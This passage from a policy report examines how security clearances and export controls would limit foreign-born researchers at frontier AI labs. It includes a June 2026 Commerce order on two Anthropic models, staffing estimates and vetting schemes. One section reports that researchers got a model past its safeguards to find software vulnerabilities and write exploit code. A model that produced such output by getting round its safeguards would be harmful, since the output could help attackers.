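The share who have become citizens may differ between labs. Google and Meta have employed AI researchers for well over a decade, so their share could plausibly be near the high value. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are younger and probably fall between the low and middle values, unless they have hired experienced researchers from older rivals in greater numbers than the public evidence shows.

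## Who can hold a security clearance

Naturalization makes a researcher eligible for a clearance, but an employer still has to sponsor the request, investigators have to check the researcher's background, and an official has to decide that access is safe.

In addition to citizenship, Executive Order 12968 requires an applicant's record to show loyalty, honesty and "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". Officials must settle any doubt in favor of national security, so no citizen has a right to a clearance. Clearance holders can see only the classified information that an official agrees they need for their work.

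A frontier lab with a classified contract would come under the federal industrial-security rule, 32 CFR Part 117. The company itself needs government approval before any employee can see classified information, and foreign investors can complicate that approval. The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories and might host a government AI project. Its order, *Personnel Security* (2022), has the same citizenship rule and sets a minimum age of 18.

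### The levels

The government classifies information by the harm a leak could do. The Energy Department has its own two access authorizations, L and Q, mainly for Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material.

| Level | Gives access to | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Information whose release could damage national security | Standard |
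| Secret | Information whose release could do serious damage | Standard |
| Top Secret | Information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage | Deeper |
| L | Secret and Confidential information, plus Restricted Data at the Confidential level | Standard |
| Q | Restricted Data at every level, plus Top Secret information and below | Deeper |

An AI researcher with a Top Secret clearance would presumably need a separate Q authorization only for work involving nuclear secrets. Much intelligence material is also controlled as sensitive compartmented information, and the agency in charge must approve each person's access separately.

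A lab can't get its staff cleared early as a precaution. Part 117 forbids contractors to build up a "cache of cleared employees", and the Energy Department forbids requesting clearances merely in anticipation of unspecified classified work. For most researchers, the wait for a clearance would therefore begin only once the lab had a classified contract or the government had taken over the lab. The exceptions are people who recently held a clearance in another job. The Energy Department can reapprove a clearance that lapsed less than 24 months ago if nothing worrying has come up since.

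### Citizens by birth

US-born researchers can be denied a clearance too. An older version of the national guidelines for these decisions, *32 CFR Part 147*, has separate headings for money, alcohol, drugs and personal conduct as well as foreign ties. Drug use could be a problem for San Francisco labs, because cannabis use that is legal in California can still count against an applicant. The Energy Department also asks for a negative drug test from the previous 90 days.

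A researcher born in Ohio may also have a Chinese husband or a bank account in Zurich, and investigators will ask about both.

Others may refuse to apply because of the loss of privacy. The executive order requires cleared employees to consent to government access to their financial records, credit reports and commercial records of foreign travel. The consent lasts as long as the clearance and for three years afterwards, although investigators can use it only on certain grounds, such as credible signs of a leak or unexplained wealth.

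### Naturalized and dual citizens

Part 117 accepts a naturalization certificate as proof of citizenship, and the executive order prohibits discrimination based on national origin. But naturalized citizens are much more likely than the US-born to have foreign ties, which officials have to consider.

Officials now decide cases under SEAD 4, guidelines that the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2016, according to the eCFR. Under "foreign influence", they consider the applicant's relatives, close friends, property, savings and business interests abroad, and whether the country in question tries to steal American secrets. They weigh these against the applicant's ties to the United States. Under "foreign preference", they look for conduct that puts another country's interests first. Years spent living abroad also matter, because applicants tend to form contacts there and investigators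 may struggle to check that period.

Under the Energy Department's order, officials must approve a clearance if they have no information in any of the areas of concern. If they do have some, they treat it as "derogatory" and must resolve it first, perhaps with written questions, an interview or advice from counterintelligence staff.

Suppose Lin, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, has parents who still live there and owns a share of their apartment. She has done nothing wrong, but an official would have to be satisfied that nobody could use her parents to pressure her. A colleague whose whole family lives in Ohio would not face that question. Lin could still get a clearance, and her fifteen years in the United States would help, but the process would probably take longer.

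Dual citizenship matters less than people often assume. The Department of Energy tells its staff to identify dual citizens but says that this status alone is not a counterintelligence warning sign. China and India, which supply the most foreign researchers, do not let people keep their citizenship after naturalizing elsewhere, so dual citizens at a frontier lab are more likely to be Canadian, British or French than Chinese or Indian.

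### What non-citizens can get

Green-card holders and people on temporary visas are eligible only for a Limited Access Authorization, which DCSA caps at the Secret level and cancels when the project ends.

The conditions are strict. Under Part 117, the person must have unique or unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific contract, and no cleared or clearable American can be readily available. An Energy Department contractor must describe the steps it took to find a US citizen. The executive order also requires that the government be able to investigate the previous ten years of the person's life. That would be hard for someone who lived in Beijing until four years ago.

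Even with an authorization, a large amount of material stays off limits:

- Top Secret information and Restricted Data
- intelligence information and communications security, such as codes and cipher equipment
- special access programs, under the Energy Department's order
- anything the United States has not approved for release to the person's country of citizenship

The last exclusion probably matters most for AI. The United States shares many secrets with Britain and Canada, so a British researcher might get access to part of a classified project. But officials seem very unlikely to approve releasing frontier model designs to China, and without that approval a Chinese citizen cannot see them, however good the person's record.

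Eligibility depends on current citizenship, not birthplace. A Canadian citizen born in Chengdu counts as Canadian, though investigators could still ask about relatives there.

The authorization is also slow to get. The employer first needs either a written decision that the information can be released to the person's country or an export license. DCSA then requires the same investigation as for a Top Secret clearance, even though access stops at Secret. Part 117 bars non-citizens from temporary access in the meantime. A lab that depended on a French researcher for a training run would probably have to manage without her for months.

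DCSA's guidance does not include a count of these authorizations. In a Q&A archived in 2004, the Department of Energy described the cases as rare and the recipients as "generally world-class scientists". A lab might argue that five or ten people have skills no available American could supply, but it could hardly claim this for each of 300 visa holders.

The Energy Department has another route for people who hold a clearance from their own government, because that government can vouch for them directly. This might help a few researchers who have worked on defense projects in allied countries, but most people at the labs have presumably never needed a clearance anywhere.

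A president who wanted to keep more of the foreign staff could rewrite the executive order without Congress. The order already lets the head of an agency make exceptions to the limits on non-citizens for substantial national security reasons. The US has trusted non-citizens with secret work before. Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, and he became a US citizen only in 1944.

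### How long a clearance takes

DCSA (2025) reports that it makes 85 percent of federal clearance decisions, so its processing times are the best guide to what a lab could expect. The latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, are averages, in days, for people at private contractors who are getting their first clearance.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
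| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

A Secret clearance takes about six and a half months, and a Top Secret clearance takes about eight (243 days). At both levels, the decision now takes longer than the investigation. In March 2026, an industry representative asked DCSA to explain why decision times were rising, according to NISPPAC (2026), an advisory committee of officials and contractors. She also complained about delays in approving contractors for sensitive compartmented information, which can add to the 243 days.

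Older figures for clearance times are lower partly because they leave out the slowest cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last three months of 2025, but only for the fastest 90 percent of cases. If nine cases take 200 days each and a tenth takes 600, the old measure gives 200 days and the new one, which counts every case, gives 240. A naturalized researcher with family in China could easily be among the slowest 10 percent, so even the new averages probably understate the wait for many of the foreign-born citizens at a lab.

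It is also hard to tell whether clearances are getting faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that investigation times for the group that includes Top Secret clearances fell from 157 days to 60, again for the fastest 90 percent. But pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the spring quarter. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight.

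A single lab would add little to that backlog, since a thousand researchers would make up less than 1 percent of the pending cases. The government could move them to the front of the queue if it considered the project important enough, but inquiries about relatives and property overseas would be harder to speed up.

Part 117 allows citizens temporary access, normally for up to a year, while the investigation continues. They can get it even at the Top Secret level, but only if no adverse information calls their eligibility into question. If officials withdraw temporary access, the person cannot appeal. Temporary access would most help US-born researchers with simple histories. Lin might have to wait for the full process if an official thought her family in Chengdu raised a doubt.

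In the first few months of a takeover, the share of American-born people could be much higher among those with access than among those who would eventually qualify. A project that could not wait would have to start with those who already had access.

### How many applicants succeed

Processing times don't measure how many people the government turns down. The Performance Accountability Council tracks twelve measures in its quarterly metrics, including pending cases and security alerts, but no approval or denial rate. Neither those metrics nor the DCSA processing times are broken down by birthplace. Approval rates for naturalized applicants from China, India or anywhere else therefore have to be assumed.

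It is reasonable to assume a lower clearance rate for people born in China than for people born in Britain, because the guidelines consider a country's spying, but how much lower is a guess. Two people from the same city can present very different risks if one has parents and a business there and the other moved to California at six with her whole family.

Even an accurate overall approval rate would probably overstate the share of researchers who would be cleared at a lab the government took over. Companies normally sponsor people they expect to pass, and people with an obvious problem tend to avoid jobs that require a clearance. A takeover would send nearly the whole research staff through the process at once, including some who chose a startup because it was unlike government work.

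However, officials have discretion, and they might look harder for ways to manage a leading researcher's foreign ties than those of someone easier to replace, because rejecting the researcher could delay a project the president cared about. But a researcher's importance could also make officials more cautious, since a spy on the core team could do enormous damage.

The executive order entitles a rejected applicant to as full a written explanation as security allows and to an appeal before a panel of at least three people. By the time an applicant won an appeal, however, they might have lost their place on the project to someone else.

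### Getting into a national laboratory

Official figures on foreigners at the national laboratories don't measure how many hold clearances, because people can be admitted without one. The executive order forbids agencies to grant a clearance just so that someone can enter a restricted area, and the Energy Department's order assumes that laboratories will escort uncleared people where necessary. A Chinese physicist, for example, can get permission to use a laboratory's X-ray source without seeing anything classified.

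The main political dispute is about this kind of access. In a January 2026 letter, Senator Tom Cotton and his colleagues wrote that the Energy Department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access to laboratory sites, information or technology in fiscal 2024. That number excludes green-card holders. The senators thought there were "likely hundreds, perhaps thousands" more Chinese citizens at the laboratories (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026).

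Cotton and Senator Mike Lee followed up in June with a letter giving figures for fiscal 2025 (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). They counted about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 people in formal employment. The visits and assignments add up to 3,200, the same as the previous year's figure, so the earlier count may have left out employees. The senators did not explain how the two sets of figures relate.

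The Washington Free Beacon repeated a much larger count of 28,028 Chinese visitors between September 2021 and August 2024, or more than 9,000 a year. It also described the total for China, Iran and Russia as "trips", so some people may be counted more than once. None of these figures measures how many Chinese nationals work on AI.

The senators argued against relying on background checks. They wrote that there are more Chinese visitors than the department's counterintelligence office can vet, that China hides people's links to the Communist Party, and that Beijing can force even an honest scientist to hand over what they know. In June they added that China's National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to help the country's intelligence services. They consider this especially dangerous for the Genesis Mission.

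Defenders of open research usually reply that the government should classify what is truly sensitive and leave the rest open. A directive that Ronald Reagan signed in 1985 took this approach, making classification the way to control federally funded basic research when national security required it. If the Energy Department classified the sensitive parts of the Genesis Mission, the clearance rules would already keep Chinese citizens out of them. A ban would mainly affect work that the laboratories intend to publish.

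They also argue that a ban would drive away people the country needs. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up gives this some support, since most of the Chinese-educated researchers they traced had stayed in the United States. If people like these could not work at the laboratories, some would presumably go to companies and universities instead, and others might go back to China.

The senators' first argument, about the number of visitors, supports hiring more counterintelligence staff as much as it supports a ban. Their point about coercion is stronger, but citizenship is a crude test for that risk. The Chinese government can threaten the parents of a naturalized American as easily as those of a visa holder, and the clearance system handles that risk case by case. Neither letter gives an example of a Chinese visitor stealing AI research from a laboratory, though such a theft might well go unnoticed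 or remain secret.

The case for open research is weaker for frontier AI than for most laboratory science. Much of a leading model's value lies in its training methods, failed experiments and weights, which are mostly unclassified company secrets. A rule that protects only classified information would leave them exposed. The government could classify more of this material, but labs would then lose the non-citizens who produced some of it.

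Cotton and Lee also introduced the GATE Act in March 2025. According to Capitol Releases, it would bar scientists from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from visiting or working at the national laboratories without a waiver from the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. In *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (June 2026), Senator Mike Lee's office blamed Democrats on the Senate energy committee for blocking the bill. If the bill became law and the government moved a frontier lab's work into a national laboratory, the lab's Chinese researchers could need a waiver even for unclassified work.

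## The June 2026 order that barred foreign staff from two Anthropic models

The government can also bar foreign researchers from a model without classifying it. The only known case at a frontier lab began on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

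### The order and its reversal

Officials phoned Anthropic at 1:15 that Friday afternoon and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

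Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as covering "any foreign national", including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It did not say in either announcement whether American employees could still use them internally. The episode therefore provides little evidence of how well a lab could work without its foreign staff.

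On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not the version the company had sold to the public.

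The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement without setting any criteria for doing so. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

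### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The immediate cause of the order was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

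David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the administration's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relays an unnamed source's claim that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos 5, which may have been another reason for the order.

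Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique had exposed nothing dangerous. It tested other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

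The published reasons for the order all concern outsiders who might misuse the models. The order seems to have covered Anthropic's employees mainly because export law classifies people by nationality, wherever they work. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) notes that Washington was also becoming more worried about insiders stealing model weights. But Lutnick exempted staff two weeks later, before the public regained access to Fable 5, so they were probably not the main concern.

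### What counts as a deemed export

A deemed export needs a license only if someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, and the June order raised doubts about every part of that test.

The first doubt is whether export controls covered the models at all. The Biden administration had written a rule covering some model weights, but the Trump administration was not enforcing it. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which, according to Lawfare, imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without the public comment a new regulation normally needs. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds, a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. That regulation is tied to particular countries, including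 China and Russia, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Britons.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as a release, because the customer gets answers but never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 Commerce Department rule under which merely potential access to a technology is not a release. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The department might reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers (distillation). On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

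These objections are much weaker when applied to the people who build a model. The Harvard Law Review essay makes an exception for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably counts as a release. A court could therefore rule that the government had no power to cut off foreign customers and still uphold a similar order covering only research staff, if the government had a valid basis for controlling the weights.

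Accounts of the order also disagree about green-card holders. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it covered them, and quoted a former Biden administration official, Chris McGuire, who called it absurd that a Canadian with a green card could not use leading American models. But Lutnick's letter used "foreign person", a term that excludes green-card holders. The letter is better evidence than a summary of it, so they were probably exempt. However, Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" would normally include them, and a company facing criminal penalties might prefer to exclude too many people rather than too few, at least for the first weekend.

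### Three rules applied to a team of ten

Suppose a research team in San Francisco has ten members. Three are Americans by birth and two are naturalized citizens. A Chinese citizen and a Canadian have green cards, and a Chinese, an Indian and a British citizen are on temporary visas.

| Team members | Order on "foreign persons" | Ban on "any foreign national", read literally | Clearance requirement |
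|---|---|---|---|
| 3 US-born citizens | Stay | Stay | Can qualify |
| 2 naturalized citizens | Stay | Stay | Can qualify |
| 2 green-card holders | Stay | Removed | Ineligible |
| 3 temporary-visa holders | Removed | Removed | Ineligible |
| **Number removed** | **3** | **5** | **5 or more** |

The clearance requirement could remove more than five people because officials can also deny clearance to citizens. The export order removes fewer people but takes effect immediately.

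The June order also covered sending the models abroad, so an American employee in London could have lost access there, even though she could qualify for a clearance.

The usual deemed-export rules are milder than the June order. Just Security notes that citizens of partner countries need no license for some controlled technology, so the British researcher might not need one. Chinese citizens have no comparable exception. Their employer has to file a separate application for each person, with a resume, and keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides.

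### No published count of the staff affected

Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department published how many employees the order covered. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) says only that "many" of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals.

A New York Times report reposted on longform.social put Anthropic's workforce at roughly 3,000 six days after the order. At that size, every ten percentage points of foreign persons would mean 300 people. But Anthropic's prospectus gave about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so either the company grew extremely fast over the summer or the June figure was too low. The company's H-1B approvals can't establish how many of its staff were foreign persons, since they cover only some of its non-citizens.

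### Fears of a wider ban

According to Just Security, which cites reporting by The Information, Trump administration officials had floated a much broader restriction that would have barred foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether. Companies objected, and the proposal was not included in the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on June 2. The officials are unnamed and the proposal's details are not public, so it is unclear whether it would have covered green-card holders or how close it came to being adopted.

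The headline of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* suggests that the Anthropic order revived the worry. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Albergotti suggested that applying the same rule to every lab might make developing frontier models illegal in practice, because so many foreigners work on them.

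That is too strong if green-card holders were exempt and the government was willing to grant licenses. Still, a lab that lost even three in ten of its researchers overnight would be in serious trouble. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go back to China (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order probably didn't last long enough to test that prediction, and no published data show a wave of departures.

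### Vetting people according to their access

Just Security argues for vetting foreign staff instead of excluding them. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities already employ foreign nationals around controlled technology under technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what. The Commerce Department expects these plans to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

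An AI lab would have to adapt the usual plan, because a model can produce sensitive information that nobody has stored in a file. Someone testing whether an unreleased model can help design a pathogen might receive controlled information in its answer. The proposal is therefore to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, as well as who opens which documents.

The amount of vetting would depend on the harm a person could do:

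- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models or run tests for dangerous biological or cyber abilities would also face questions about travel, contacts and financial ties abroad.
- The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to the government's own clearance review, with continuous checks afterwards.

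Under this scheme a Chinese citizen could keep working on most of a lab's research. The hardest cases involve military technology, for which the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. A lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under those rules, so Just Security accepts that labs may have to keep some employees out of weapons-related testing entirely.

Companies would also need help, partly because California law restricts how they investigate employees. A lab there that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee generally has to disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shown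 to its subject.

The federal government could keep the sensitive material itself and give the lab only a recommendation. It had promised something similar a week before the Anthropic order. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the president told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form voluntary partnerships with AI companies within 120 days, or by about early October. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* lists the forms of support as including help with personnel vetting, threat intelligence and joint security exercises.

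### The security case against relying on vetting

Vetting can reduce the risk from each employee, but a lab needs only one thief to lose its weights, and it cannot get them back. Suppose 100 people can copy the weights and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%

Vetting that halved everyone's risk would still leave a 4.9 percent chance each year. Barring half of the 100 people would lower the chance by the same amount if everyone were equally risky, and by more if most of the risk came from the people barred. Supporters of a nationality rule believe most of it does, because Beijing can put pressure on its citizens. A background check mostly covers the past, and an honest researcher with a clean record could come under that pressure later.

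The questions about foreign contacts are also hard to use well. Almost anyone with parents in Shanghai has regular contact with China and reasons to travel there. A lab that disqualified people for this would still exclude most of its Chinese staff, but it would learn little from the questions if it ignored such ties. Companies also have a commercial motive to be lenient with researchers they badly need.

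However, a nationality rule does nothing about disloyal Americans or about naturalized citizens with family in China. Limiting the number of people who can copy the weights reduces the risk from all of them. In the same example, cutting access from 100 people to 20 lowers the yearly risk to about 2 percent without any vetting.

The government could also limit a citizenship rule to the small group who can copy the weights. If 20 of a lab's 1,000 researchers could do so, and half of the researchers at every level were non-citizens, the rule would move ten people to other work, whereas a rule for the whole research staff would remove 500. This depends on the lab building systems that let the other 980 run experiments on a model without being able to copy its weights.

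## Estimating how much of the staff could be cleared

These estimates assume that the government has taken over a lab and classified all of its research, so every researcher needs a clearance. If it classified only the work of the few people who can copy a model's weights, the citizenship of everyone else would hardly matter. The estimates cover research staff in US offices. They are this report's own calculations, and several of the inputs are guesses.

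### What holds whatever the naturalization rate

If the foreign-born share F is between 50 and 75 percent, then 25 to 50 percent of the staff (1 − F) are US citizens even if none of the immigrants have naturalized.

The labs' H-1B filings show that some of their foreign-born researchers are not citizens, so the citizen share must be below 100 percent. In the doctorate survey, 83 percent of the foreign-born aged 45 and over were citizens. If a lab were 70 percent foreign-born and its immigrants had naturalized at the same rate, 88 percent of its researchers would be citizens. That is a more realistic ceiling, and because lab staff are probably much younger, the true figure should be well below it.

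There is no comparable minimum for the clearable share, because officials could in principle reject any number of citizens. Estimating it requires approval rates.

### Three cases

If *p* is the approval rate for citizens by birth and *q* the rate for naturalized citizens, then:

clearable share = (1 − F) × *p* + F × n × *q*

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born share, F | 75% | 70% | 50% |
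| Naturalized fraction of the foreign-born, n | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| **US citizens** | **36%** | **51%** | **75%** |
| Approval rate for citizens by birth, *p* (guess) | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Approval rate for naturalized citizens, *q* (guess) | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| **Clearable after ordinary processing** | **26%** | **42%** | **70%** |

The values of n are the low, middle and high estimates from the surveys. Like n, F is based on birthplace. In the low case, F is 75 percent, the estimate for the AI PhDs Google hired. In the middle case, it is 70 percent, which lies between the rough estimate of 66 percent for GPT-5's contributors and the 73 percent for US-based conference authors. If F were 66 percent in the middle case and n stayed the same, 54 percent of the staff would be citizens instead of 51 percent.

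The 50 percent in the high case is generous. In 2019 Hu reported in the South China Morning Post that 59 percent of employed US computer scientists with PhDs were born abroad, according to CSET. A lab's foreign-born share could be lower if it hired many engineers straight from American colleges, but there is no evidence from the labs that any has.

No agency publishes approval rates that fit this situation. The middle case assumes that one in ten US-born researchers would be denied clearance or withdraw because of drugs, debts or foreign ties. The assumed approval rate for naturalized citizens is lower because more of them have foreign ties.

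In the low and high cases, every input shifts the estimate in the same direction, which would normally make these cases unlikely. The low case is more likely than it looks, because a young lab that recruited heavily from abroad would have both a high F and a low n. An older company might have both a high F and a high n. With F at 75 percent, n at 50 percent and the middle approval rates, 63 percent of the researchers would be citizens and 49 percent could be cleared. Google may be closer to this than to any of the three cases in the table.

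### In the first weeks, after a year and after five years

On the day of a takeover almost nobody would have a clearance, though some citizens could start on temporary access while their investigations continued.

The next table also relies on guesses, this time about the share of eventually approved researchers who get temporary access within the first weeks. The low case assumes 10 percent of the US-born and none of the naturalized citizens, the middle case 50 and 10 percent, and the high case 80 and 40 percent.

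| Share of research staff with access | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first weeks, on temporary access | 2% | 15% | 47% |
| After about a year of ordinary processing | 26% | 42% | 70% |
| After five years of further naturalization | 31% | 52% | 81% |

A year should be enough for most citizens, given the average of about eight months for a first Top Secret clearance.

The last row assumes that the same people stay and that n rises by three percentage points a year in the low case, four in the middle case and five in the high case. Graduates in the doctorate survey gained about four to six points a year, and the low case allows for a continuing slowdown in naturalizations. Anyone who naturalized near the end of the five years would need several more months to get a clearance.

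Few projects could count on that last gain. Lin, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, became a citizen in 2025. If the takeover had come in 2021, she would have had a green card and a four-year wait for citizenship. The lab would have needed to find unclassified work for her until then, and by 2025 her knowledge of its main models would have been badly out of date.

### The middle case by country of birth

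Evidence on the share of Chinese researchers at the labs ranges from 15 percent of GPT-5's contributors, who have a Chinese degree, to half of the people on a leaked Meta list, who were said to come from China. The breakdown below uses assumed shares of 30 percent for staff born in China and 10 percent for those born in India. The India figure is a little under the upper limit of 12 percent from the conference data.

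| Born in | Researchers | US citizens | Approval rate (guess) | Clearable | Clearable share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 300 | 90% | 270 | 90% |
| China | 300 (guess) | 87 | 50% | 44 | 15% |
| India | 100 (guess) | 23 | 80% | 18 | 18% |
| Elsewhere | 300 (guess) | 100 | 85% | 85 | 28% |
| All | 1,000 | 510 | | 417 | 42% |

The row for the United States includes people born abroad as American citizens. The citizen counts for China and India use each country's naturalized share in the census data on science and technology workers, and "elsewhere" uses the average of the seven other countries with published figures. The workers in the census data have generally been in the United States longer than lab staff, so the calculation scales all the shares down until the total matches the middle value of n, 30 percent. The approval rates average 70 percent across naturalized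 citizens, as in the middle case.

Americans by birth make up 30 percent of the original staff and 65 percent of those who could be cleared. The Chinese-born share falls from 30 percent to about 11 percent.

The clearable share depends little on how many of the immigrants are Chinese. It would be 39 percent if half of the lab's researchers were born in China and the number from India stayed the same, and 44 percent if only 15 percent were born in China. Most recent immigrants are not citizens, wherever they come from, so a German researcher in place of a Chinese one would usually be ineligible too.

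The German might still be more useful to a classified project, because officials could at least consider a citizen of a close ally for a limited authorization. Of the 490 non-citizens in this example, about 213 were born in China, 77 in India and 200 elsewhere. Some of the last group would also be citizens of close allies.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time. The inputs include willingness to join, which is set at 100 percent in all three cases.

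| Input changed | Values tried | Clearable share |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born share, F | 75% to 50% | 38% to 56% |
| Naturalized fraction, n | 15% to 50% | 34% to 52% |
| Approval rate for citizens by birth | 80% to 95% | 39% to 43% |
| Approval rate for naturalized citizens | 50% to 90% | 38% to 46% |
| Eligible people who agree to join | 50% to 100% | 21% to 42% |

F and n each change the result by about 17 points. Most of F's effect comes from the 50 percent figure, which has little support. Most of the evidence puts F between 66 and 75 percent, and within that range the clearable share changes by only six points. The evidence on n is much weaker, because n depends on the ages and arrival dates of staff whom nobody has surveyed. The most useful statistic a lab could publish would be the number of its US researchers who are citizens, because it would replace both F and n.

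Uncertainty about approval rates has only a modest effect on the estimate. Even if officials rejected every Chinese-born citizen in the example, the clearable share would fall only from 42 to 37 percent. Willingness has the widest range of any input and is the hardest to estimate before a takeover.

### Why a headcount can mislead

A lab that kept 42 percent of its researchers could keep more or less than 42 percent of its research output, depending on who could be cleared. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 researchers do half of the important work, and that the overall clearable number is still 417. If 25 of those 100 can be cleared, the lab keeps about 34 percent of its output. If 50 can be cleared, it keeps about 45 percent.

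Some evidence supports the less favorable version. All 11 researchers on Meta's June 2025 list were immigrants, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that in studies of top AI papers, authors originally from China contributed at least as much to American output as authors from the United States. However, both facts concern origin rather than citizenship. Senior immigrants have had more time to naturalize than junior ones, so a lab's most important foreign-born researchers could well include a higher share of citizens than the rest.

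A single researcher can matter a great deal. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University and worked at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, where he and his co-authors developed ResNet, a design that made very deep neural networks trainable. 凤凰网 reports that, by *Nature*'s count, the ResNet paper is the most cited of this century. He now has tenure at MIT and a part-time post at Google DeepMind. A talent tracker would identify him as being of Chinese origin from his career history, but could not tell from it whether he could be cleared.

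Headcounts also don't measure the damage to teams. If 41.7 percent of researchers could be cleared and they were spread randomly across teams, about 1 in 80 five-person teams would keep all their members. Almost every team would have to reorganize, even those that lost only one or two people, and the people leaving might be the only ones who understood some part of the training code.

The estimate could also overstate the problem, because many jobs might never involve classified information. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, says that most work at the labs doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. The strictest protections would therefore apply only to small groups.

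Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 research jobs needed a clearance. If the people in those jobs were typical of the lab, 83 could be cleared and 117 would have to move to other work. The lab would have 334 clearable researchers in its other 800 jobs, more than the number of replacements it needed, but an expert on testing chatbots can't quickly take over from someone who keeps a training run stable across thousands of chips.

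### Eligible people who might refuse

A takeover would be demanding even for staff who could pass a background check. The check may include a polygraph test, and monitoring continues afterwards. Anne Neuberger, the National Security Agency's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden's leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to treat trusted insiders as a possible threat. It began requiring two people to approve decisions involving sensitive data and watched staff for unusual behavior.

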